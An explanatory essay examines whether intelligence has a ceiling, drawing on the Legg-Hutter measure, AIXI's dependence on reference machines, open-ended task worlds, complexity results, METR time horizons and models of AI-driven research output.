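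Goldblum and colleagues used small neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real data sets, and most shrank far more than random labels could have. They also converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into images with one pixel per column. A network designed for photographs still predicted the labels well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They argue that this worked because the network favours simple rules and the data tend to follow them.

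Language models seem to have a similar preference. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to sequences that needed longer ones. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

This is good evidence that one learner can do well on many kinds of real problems. But people tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so published data sets may make the world look more predictable than it is. A real learner also can't always find a short description of the data when one exists, as with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

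### Does a preference for simplicity settle the matter?

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which might yield a single ceiling if the real world favours simple patterns. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular prior. A more specific difficulty is that simplicity depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which we measure the length of programs.

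For prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. Suppose a 500-bit program can translate from one machine's language to another's. Switching machines then lengthens the shortest program for any sequence by at most 500 bits. On a sequence that involves no chance, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most one mistake per bit of that program, so the switch raises the limit on its mistakes by at most 500, even if the sequence goes on forever.

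Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, which has to act as well as predict, has no such protection.

Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any policy that a program can follow:

1. Take an ordinary simplicity prior and add an environment that behaves just as that prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on.
2. Give this environment most of the weight.
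3. The agent now expects to lose almost everything by deviating, so it follows the policy unless the policy's own prospects are very poor.
4. While it follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions. Nothing the agent sees can make the threat seem less likely.

Suppose the policy is to keep playing a slot machine that pays an average of 0.1 per round, while the one next to it always pays 1. If the added environment has about 95% of the weight, the agent expects at most 0.048 per round from switching, so it stays at the first slot machine and never discovers its mistake. A reference machine can produce this prior even though programs from the original reference machine need only about five extra bits to run on it. Those five bits would add at most about five mistakes in prediction, but here the agent loses 90% of its possible reward forever.

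Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about Legg and Hutter's measure:

- AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior comes from one reference machine and the measure uses another.
- For any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.
- If nothing counts after a fixed last step, there is a reference machine that gives every agent the same score.

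The last result resembles a no free lunch theorem, although the measure still gives more weight to shorter programs. If the agent has two actions, "left" and "right", and takes m steps, every program on this machine begins with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at one of the steps. All combinations of these bits have the same weight, so on average the environment responds to both actions in the same way, and neither is better.

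Leike and Hutter also consider Pareto optimality, a standard that uses no weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent meets this standard, so it is useless as a ceiling. Whenever a rival does better in one environment, the original agent does better in another, which gives it full reward and the rival nothing from the first point where their actions differ.

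So every reference machine defines its own maximum, and AIXI reaches it if it uses the same machine. But changing the machine can change which agent is best and how the others rank. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective" and AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and a measure based on an ordinary programming language probably wouldn't put a program that does nothing near the top. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. If we require short translations to and from some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice in 2010 by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

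Another solution is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best available to it in any computable environment, whatever reference machine it uses. This standard doesn't depend on the machine, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. To meet it, BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because it is then doing as well as it still can.

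### Bennett's fixed vocabulary

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) blames the problem on treating software as a mind separate from the machine that runs it. Bennett instead begins with a vocabulary, a set of true-or-false statements that a particular physical system can express. Within a fixed vocabulary, the best learner chooses the "weakest" policy that fits its examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. Bennett proves that this policy has the best chance of working on new tasks.

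A richer vocabulary can raise this upper bound, but no real system can reach the highest bound, which would require a vocabulary containing every possible statement about the environment.

Bennett calls the bound objective because it doesn't depend on the length of any program, but it does depend on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption on the grounds that any other would mean the environment favored some goals over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weights seems to apply here too, since someone with good reason to expect certain tasks could do better with a policy suited to those tasks.

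## Do open-ended worlds remove the ceiling?

A richer world raises the ceiling on some measures of intelligence but not on others. A closed task world has a fixed set of tasks, each with a best possible result, so no agent can do better than one that achieves every one of those results. An open-ended task world keeps producing new and harder tasks, so no agent ever finishes them all.

### From tic-tac-toe to unplayable games

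In Hutter's comparison, tic-tac-toe and chess both have a ceiling, but only tic-tac-toe's is easy to reach. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, so a table listing a best move for each is enough to play optimally.

Chess has something like 10^44 positions. Real programs can get closer to its ceiling, but full search won't take them all the way.

Hutter adds that it is easy to design a game whose optimal strategy would be too demanding for a computer made from all the matter in the accessible universe. That game would still have a ceiling, but it would be physically impossible to reach.

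A game can be enormous and still be easy to play perfectly, though. In one version of Nim, two players start with two equal piles of stones and take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win by copying the first player's moves on the other pile. This works even with 10^100 stones in each pile, when no computer could search the whole game. So the size of chess doesn't prove that perfect chess is infeasible, since there might be a shortcut nobody has found.

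The real world is much richer than chess, and Hutter allows that its richness may have no limit. If so, he thinks the scale of intelligence might be unbounded, "but not necessarily". Legg and Hutter's measure covers every environment a computer can simulate, including worlds that never stop producing new tasks, but it has a maximum.

### A safe with a million codes

Suppose the list of possible codes for the safe grows from 1,024 to 1,048,576, which is 2^20. The ceilings change as follows:

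| Ceiling | 1,024 codes | 1,048,576 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimization power | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Shortest average message that records the code | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Fewest questions that always identify the code | 10 | 20 |
| Most information learned per answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Highest reward | 1 | 1 |

Optimization power doubles because the agent now hits one target among a million instead of one among a thousand. The message gets longer because there is more to record. But a yes/no answer still carries at most one bit on average, and opening the door still earns a reward of 1. The richer world therefore raises the ceiling on optimization power, but not on efficiency or reward.

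Enlarging the world can even lower a ceiling. If the owner still allows only ten questions, the best possible chance of opening the safe falls from 100% to about 0.1%.

An agent could face an endless series of safes, in which the nth safe has 2^n codes and pays a reward of 1/2^n. Opening the first 100 takes 5,050 questions and 5,050 bits of optimization power. The total optimization power grows without limit as the agent opens more safes, but the total reward never exceeds 1.

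The same short program can open every safe in the series by repeatedly halving the list of possible codes. An agent that has opened a million safes has more bits than one that has opened ten, but it isn't necessarily more intelligent. An open-ended world requires more intelligence only if its tasks become different as well as longer.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. It is open-ended if the observer finds the sequence both novel and learnable:

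$$\text{novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. Novelty means there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. Learnability means seeing more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

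For example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading the papers in between would help. By contrast, a television that shows random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the probabilities. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The codes in the endless series of safes aren't learnable either. Each is longer than the last, but knowing the old codes doesn't help anyone predict a new one.

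This definition doesn't rule out a ceiling. Go has a ceiling whoever is observing, but whether a Go program counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and Hughes and colleagues consider systems like it open-ended for expert human players. But an oracle that already knew the optimal strategy, and judged AlphaZero by its win rate against that strategy, would never find it novel. For an average player, AlphaZero's style eventually becomes too strange to learn from.

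Novelty doesn't require unlimited difficulty either, because the observer's errors could rise through 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on without ever passing 1. Hughes and colleagues also give a compression-based version of the definition, in which there is always a later artifact that takes more bits to encode. Bits come in whole numbers, so under this version the lengths must grow without limit.

An observer with unlimited computing power is much harder to surprise. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the whole sequence without using chance. Given an artifact's place in the sequence, the observer can describe it in about 1,000 bits by describing the program and running it. The descriptions can't keep getting longer, so the system isn't open-ended for this observer. A fixed program can stay novel forever only to observers with limited computing power, unless it also draws on chance or outside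 data.

### Systems that set their own tasks

Early systems that generate their own training tasks seem to run out of novelty. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion possible task variants, but Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They expect novelty to level off in POET too, which evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, once its agents can cross every course the system can generate.

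Newer systems use language models to write the tasks, so there is no fixed list to exhaust. In 2025, SPIRAL trained language models by having them play competitive word games against themselves, and SPICE had them write questions from a collection of documents. SPADE (2026) goes further and generates new environments as executable programs.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. In *SCOPE* (2026), one copy of a model writes tasks, a second attempts each several times, and a third grades the attempts. The system keeps only tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. A robot system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) favors tasks it completes about half the time. As with yes/no questions about the safe, a pass/fail result gives the most information when both outcomes are equally likely.

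The robot also prefers unfamiliar combinations of objects and skills. A combination gets a novelty score of 1 if the robot has never tried it, 0.5 after three attempts and 0.1 after 99. With a fixed set of objects and skills, these scores gradually fall towards zero, so the robot needs a supply of new ones to keep finding novel combinations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, argues that language models also need a continuing stream of both new tasks and new settings in which to carry them out, and that the basic ways of generating experience don't provide both on their own.

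Another constraint is the need to check answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that most self-play research focuses on areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. Short stories and scientific hypotheses are much harder to check. SCOPE uses a language model as the judge, but that model stays fixed while the others get better, which probably limits how much they can usefully improve. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not be enough in areas where nothing can reliably rate the output.

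People also still decide what counts as progress. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that earlier self-directed systems relied on their designers' choice of task generator or signal, such as prediction error, novelty or reward. A supply of harder tasks may not be enough either. According to *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026), a curriculum is open-ended only if the agent keeps discovering reusable skills that combine to solve new families of tasks. The endless safes fail this test too, because one skill opens them all.

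An experiment can show that a system was still producing novelty when the researchers stopped watching, but not that it will stay open-ended forever.

### Can competition supply endless difficulty?

A game gets harder when the opponent improves. Hughes and colleagues note that when several agents learn at once, the best strategy for each keeps changing, perhaps without end. But if the game is fixed and has an optimal strategy, competition can only push the players towards that strategy. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players will draw every game.

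Strategies can also keep changing without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of players could shift from favouring rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, with each new strategy beating the one before it. A player who chooses among the three at random with equal probability has already reached the ceiling, because no opponent can beat that strategy on average.

Self-play can also leave surprising gaps. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat strong Go programs modelled on AlphaZero. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* warns that self-play may produce a collection of brittle tricks, and *SPADE* notes that training large language models this way is often unstable.

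Some contests have no best player. In Hibbard's game between predictors and evaders, every predictor program loses to some evader. Another predictor can learn to beat that evader, but a new evader can defeat it in turn, and this can continue without end. Each new player may need more computing time than the last, though, so real machines would eventually have to stop.

Hutter expects competition among artificial agents to push them towards AIXI, limited only by computing power. If so, competition would move agents towards the ceiling on the Legg-Hutter measure but not past it. But AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate another AIXI. We therefore can't infer from AIXI's optimality how well it would do among other AIXIs.

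### Proved limits and supposed limits

Some limits on what an intelligent agent can do are theorems, while others are conjectures that people believe because nobody has found a way around them. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced two important results about such limits, proving one and refuting another.

The proved limit concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the minimum to be 2, because the answer has n² entries and any method must produce them all.

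The minimum exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how this was established. In October, OpenAI published a proof that methods with this exponent exist, at least for complex numbers, and other researchers found their own proofs and extended the result. Three of them also showed that this type of argument couldn't give a lower exponent, though a different approach still might have. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

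The November proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose an algorithm has an exponent below 9/4.
2. It could then repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks.
4. Enough rounds of shrinking would take them below that minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

The paper also gives a minimum for each size of table. For n = 10,000, any method that uses only ordinary arithmetic needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The schoolbook method uses a trillion. A more intelligent designer might find a method that uses fewer than a trillion, but not one that uses fewer than 500 million.

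The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has n yes/no variables and a list of conditions, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or don't invite Carol". The task is to decide whether some combination of choices meets every condition. Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

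In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes roughly

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which appeared in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those problems may still be hard, but researchers can no longer use that argument to show it. The new algorithm also doesn't help with every hard problem. The best methods for finding the shortest route through n cities, for instance, still take about 2^n steps.

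The refutation hasn't changed the practical limit. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm just checks every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large.

The two results also show that expert expectations can be wrong in either direction, since matrix multiplication turned out to be harder than many had expected and 3-SAT easier. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed in limits like these. One of the main reasons was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which is not mathematical evidence, according to the draft.

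The limit on compressing a pseudorandom generator's output is another supposed limit, since nobody has proved that secure generators exist.

### Why mathematics has no last problem

In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. Even a machine that solved every problem on today's lists would always have more mathematics to do.

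The argument goes back to Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s. One version runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program will eventually stop.
2. We could then write a program that runs H on itself and does the opposite. If H answers "stops", the program runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", it stops.
3. H is wrong about this program, so H can't exist.
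4. Now take any list of axioms that a program can generate and that leads only to true conclusions. If proofs from these axioms could settle whether every program stops, we could build H by searching through all possible proofs until we found the answer.
5. Since H can't exist, there is some program whose fate the axioms can't settle.

Adding a new axiom could settle that case, but the same argument then applies to the longer list, so no list of axioms that a program can generate will settle every case.

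Difficulty also has no limit within a single list of axioms, if they are strong enough to prove that a program stops whenever it does. Suppose we could calculate how long a proof might need to be from the length of the statement it proves. We could then decide whether a program stops by checking every proof up to that length, which would again give us H. So for any limit we could calculate this way, some short theorems have only longer proofs.

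Faster algorithms can't remove this obstacle. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a "yes" would in theory provide an efficient way to prove any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. But some proofs will always be too long for whatever computer is available.

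Mathematics is therefore an open-ended task world that no machine can complete. But a mathematics test can still have a highest possible score if each problem is worth half as much as the one before, as with the endless safes.

### Ceilings that more tasks don't remove

An endless supply of tasks prevents an agent from running out of things to do, but the agent may stop improving for other reasons. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an AI that is improving itself:

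- Limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner has to do experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and may be unable to predict a chaotic system or the behaviour of other agents.
- Limits of intelligence per unit of resource. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and it would take a long time to reach the others.
- Limits of the type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
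- Limits of the type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make much worse use of its computing power than some other design would.
- Limits of training data. The available data lack much of what some skills require, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or depends on context.
- Earlier limits. The AI that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

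Only the first kind applies to every possible agent. The safe shows why experiments matter, since no amount of thought can identify the code without some answers from the owner. In Nim, an unbalanced game, a superintelligence that has to go first with two equal piles will lose to a child who knows to copy its moves.

Chaotic systems limit prediction because small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. A better reasoner can make full use of the measurements, but it can't determine the starting conditions more precisely than the measurements allow.

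An AI could get past some of the other ceilings by changing its hardware or algorithms, or by collecting more data. More resources would help too, but Ord expects expansion beyond the solar system to be slow, with available resources growing as the cube of time. Doubling the time would multiply them by only eight.

Ord notes that an intelligence explosion might stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, although people sometimes assume it would continue until it reached them. Two explosions that began with different AI systems might also stop at different levels.

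## Does a bounded score mean bounded capability?

A maximum score doesn't by itself limit what a system can do. We can always convert a bounded score into an unbounded one without changing how any two systems rank, so the same progress can level off on one scale and grow without limit on another.

Hutter uses chess to show that a bounded score can be rescaled into an unbounded one. Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence I = 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t, for times between 0 and 1. Intelligence then rises steadily to 1 and stops, which doesn't look like an explosion. If we instead score each program by 1/(1 − I), better programs still get higher scores, but the score is 2 when I is 0.5, 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

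Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts it would be a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly more intelligent than one at t, and a program at 1 is only 1,000 times more intelligent than one at 0.001, not infinitely more. His argument assumes that equal steps on the original scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which someone who prefers the other scale would deny. On the other scale, going from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the score from 500 to 1,000, while going from 0 to 0.001 barely changes it.

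Hutter also suggests that among agents close to AIXI, which has the highest Legg-Hutter score, a tiny lead might decide which ones survive or gain power. He compares this to races, where a split second often decides who wins and the winner takes everything, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

### What rescaling can and can't change

A monotone rescaling changes the numbers but keeps the systems in the same order, so it can't create or remove a best system. The perfect chess program ranks first on both of Hutter's scales.

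Reliability is a practical example. Suppose an agent has to complete a series of steps, and a single error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, its chances are:

| Reliability per step | 1/(1 − reliability) | 10 steps without error | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 90% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |

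The three agents look nearly equal in the first column. On a task of 1,000 steps, one almost always fails and another usually succeeds. On a task of ten steps their results are close, and on a task of 100,000 steps all three almost always fail. How much an improvement matters therefore depends on the length of the task and whether errors are fatal, as well as on the reliability scores. An agent with 99% reliability that caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors could do as well as an agent with 99.9% reliability that repaired none.

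The second column is Hutter's rescaling, which here equals the average number of steps an agent takes up to and including its first error.

Which scale is right depends on the purpose. If someone pays the agents for each correct step, the 99.99% agent earns only about 0.1% more than the 99.9% agent, and the original scale describes the difference well. But suppose the two agents play a game in which each takes one step per round and the first to make an error loses, with play continuing if both make an error in the same round. The 99.99% agent wins about 91% of the time. A 99% agent would do about as well against a 90% agent, although its lead in reliability is 100 times as large. The 99.99% agent's odds of winning almost exactly match the ratio of the two agents' scores on the 1/(1 − I) scale, so Hutter's point about tiny leads is correct for contests of this kind.

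### Elo ratings and perfect players

Elo, the chess rating system, has no fixed maximum. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual chess scale, multiplying a player's strength by ten adds 400 points.

Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every few years. If we ignore draws, its progress looks like this:

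| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The first column rises in a straight line, the second grows exponentially, and the third flattens below 100%. Ord complains that papers describe progress in chess AI as merely linear when they could equally call it exponential. Someone who looked only at the third column could say that progress had almost stopped.

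A perfect player's rating can be finite or infinite. If a player takes a share p of the points against an opponent, with a draw counting as half a point, its lead over that opponent is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a program rated 3,000 draws one game in five against the perfect player and loses the rest. The program takes 10% of the points, so the perfect player outscores it 9 to 1 and has a rating of about 3,382. If the program drew only one game in 50, the perfect player's rating would be about 3,798. The formula gives an infinite rating only if the program never scores.

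In games like chess and tic-tac-toe, a player that chooses its moves at random has some chance of playing perfectly. A perfect player's rating lead over it is therefore finite, as long as the players alternate who goes first, but the lead can be enormous. If the random player had to find the one correct move out of 30 a hundred times in a row to get a draw, the lead would be about 59,000 points. Real ratings would probably differ from this figure, because it comes from a model in which one number per player accounts for the results of every pairing.

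### Infinities that come from the scale

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Strength and Elo are similar. If a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and if the quantity reached infinity on some date, its logarithm would reach infinity on the same date. So people who use similar measures will agree about whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but they may disagree about whether it is linear, exponential or faster.

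Strength and the share of games won are not similar measures, since strength can grow forever while the share stays below 100%. Ord points out that a measure of ability in a single domain could also go to infinity while a broader measure did not, and that the date when the narrow measure did so would just be the date when AI had effectively solved that domain.

He borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contains two infinities, one at the centre and one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon results from the choice of coordinates and disappears in others. The infinity at the centre remains in all coordinates.

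Ord's example for AI is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. It becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. This is not paradoxical, since a tic-tac-toe program with a correct table of moves already has an infinite mean time between mistakes, as long as the computer keeps working.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon for AI models, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays experts to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time human experts need. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on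 them.

Ord considers the time horizon somewhat like a mean time between failures. In the simplest model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. As the failure rate fell towards zero, all three horizons would grow without limit. Real results fit this model less neatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended heavily on the particular task, not only on its length.

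An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. Ord thinks such a system might still lack creativity, the ability to learn from few examples, or the ability to keep learning. Other systems could also be far more capable, solving harder problems with much less computing power. A model can't extend its horizon by stringing together short tasks, since METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

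The horizon has grown very quickly. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update covers longer tasks and puts the best models' horizons at about a work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, a steady 3.3 doublings on a logarithmic scale.

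Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal improvements, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's measured horizon could therefore rise sharply in the 2-to-30-minute range without the model improving much.

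The horizons are also less certain than the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence that horizons are growing exponentially in human time, but whether intelligence is also growing exponentially depends on how much more intelligence each doubling of the horizon represents.

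### An unlimited input with a limited effect

An input can also grow without limit while its effect stays finite. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model:

- $L$ is the number of human researchers.
- $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do.
- $X$ is effective compute, the amount of work that AIs can do on a fixed stock of computers, counted in human researchers. It rises as AI becomes more efficient.
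- $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another.

Even if effective compute is unlimited, research output can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The formula is easiest to check when σ is 0.5. The model then behaves as if each project passed through all the tasks in turn, and output depended on the total time. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited compute, those tasks take no time, which removes 90% of the total. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which now have ten times as many staff and take a tenth as long. A project therefore takes 1% of the original time, and output is 100 times what people could produce alone, which matches the formula's 1/0.1².

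For other values of σ, the tasks that AI can do drop out of the model's total as compute becomes unlimited, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − α) researchers. That leaves

$$\left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

which agrees with Tadepalli's result.

With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output approaches its limit like this:

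| Effective compute | Research output |
|---|---|
| 9 L | 10 L |
| 100 L | 55 L |
| 1,000 L | 93 L |
| 1,000,000 L | 99.99 L |
| unlimited | 100 L |

The last thousandfold increase in effective compute in the table raises research output by only about 8%, so research output would level off even while effective compute grew explosively.

The limit depends heavily on σ. It is 366 L at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, but close to 10 L if tasks can barely substitute for one another. It also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating 99% of them instead of 90% raises the limit from 100 L to 10,000 L. The limit therefore applies only to AI with a given range of abilities. Tadepalli concludes that a self-sustaining explosion needs both the range of tasks and the efficiency to improve fast enough. His model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully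 automated research, where this limit would disappear. It also omits the computing power that experiments require, which could separately limit research.

Tadepalli also converts time horizons into the share of research work that AI can do. By his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half the work today, three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. The horizon has no maximum, but the share that AI can do can't exceed 100%, so the same progress can be measured on either an unbounded or a bounded scale. The conversion rate is quite uncertain. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

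### Tests that models have nearly finished

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, reached this point in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% and calls the tier saturated.

Two models could both solve every FrontierMath problem, yet one could still be much better at mathematics than the other, because the benchmark includes only some of the problems in mathematics. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe, by contrast, leaves no room for improvement at the game.

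A score near the maximum can also hide failures. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try. If the first always fails the same 3%, it will still get 97% of the questions right five times in a row. If the second has an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly on every try, it will get only about 86% of them right five times in a row.

### Indexes without a fixed top

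Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and has no maximum score. It works rather like Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each benchmark has an estimated difficulty, and a model scores higher for doing well on difficult ones.

Such an index still depends on tests that models sometimes fail. In a simple version, a model that gets half of a benchmark right has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and its estimated capability rises with the logarithm of its odds of success. A model that got everything right on every benchmark would have no finite score, just as a chess player who won every game would have no finite rating. The index could rank that model against other perfect scorers only after someone wrote a harder test.

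A single index also combines abilities that don't always go together. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall order therefore depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, whereas no monotone rescaling of the index can change the order of two models.

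Claims about the pace of progress depend on how much capability each point on a scale represents, as well as on how the scale ranks systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times and relies partly on the Epoch index. Suppose a developer's score rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. The pace of progress has doubled if every point represents the same gain in capability, but it has stayed constant if points in the higher range represent half as much.

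### What could justify one scale over another?

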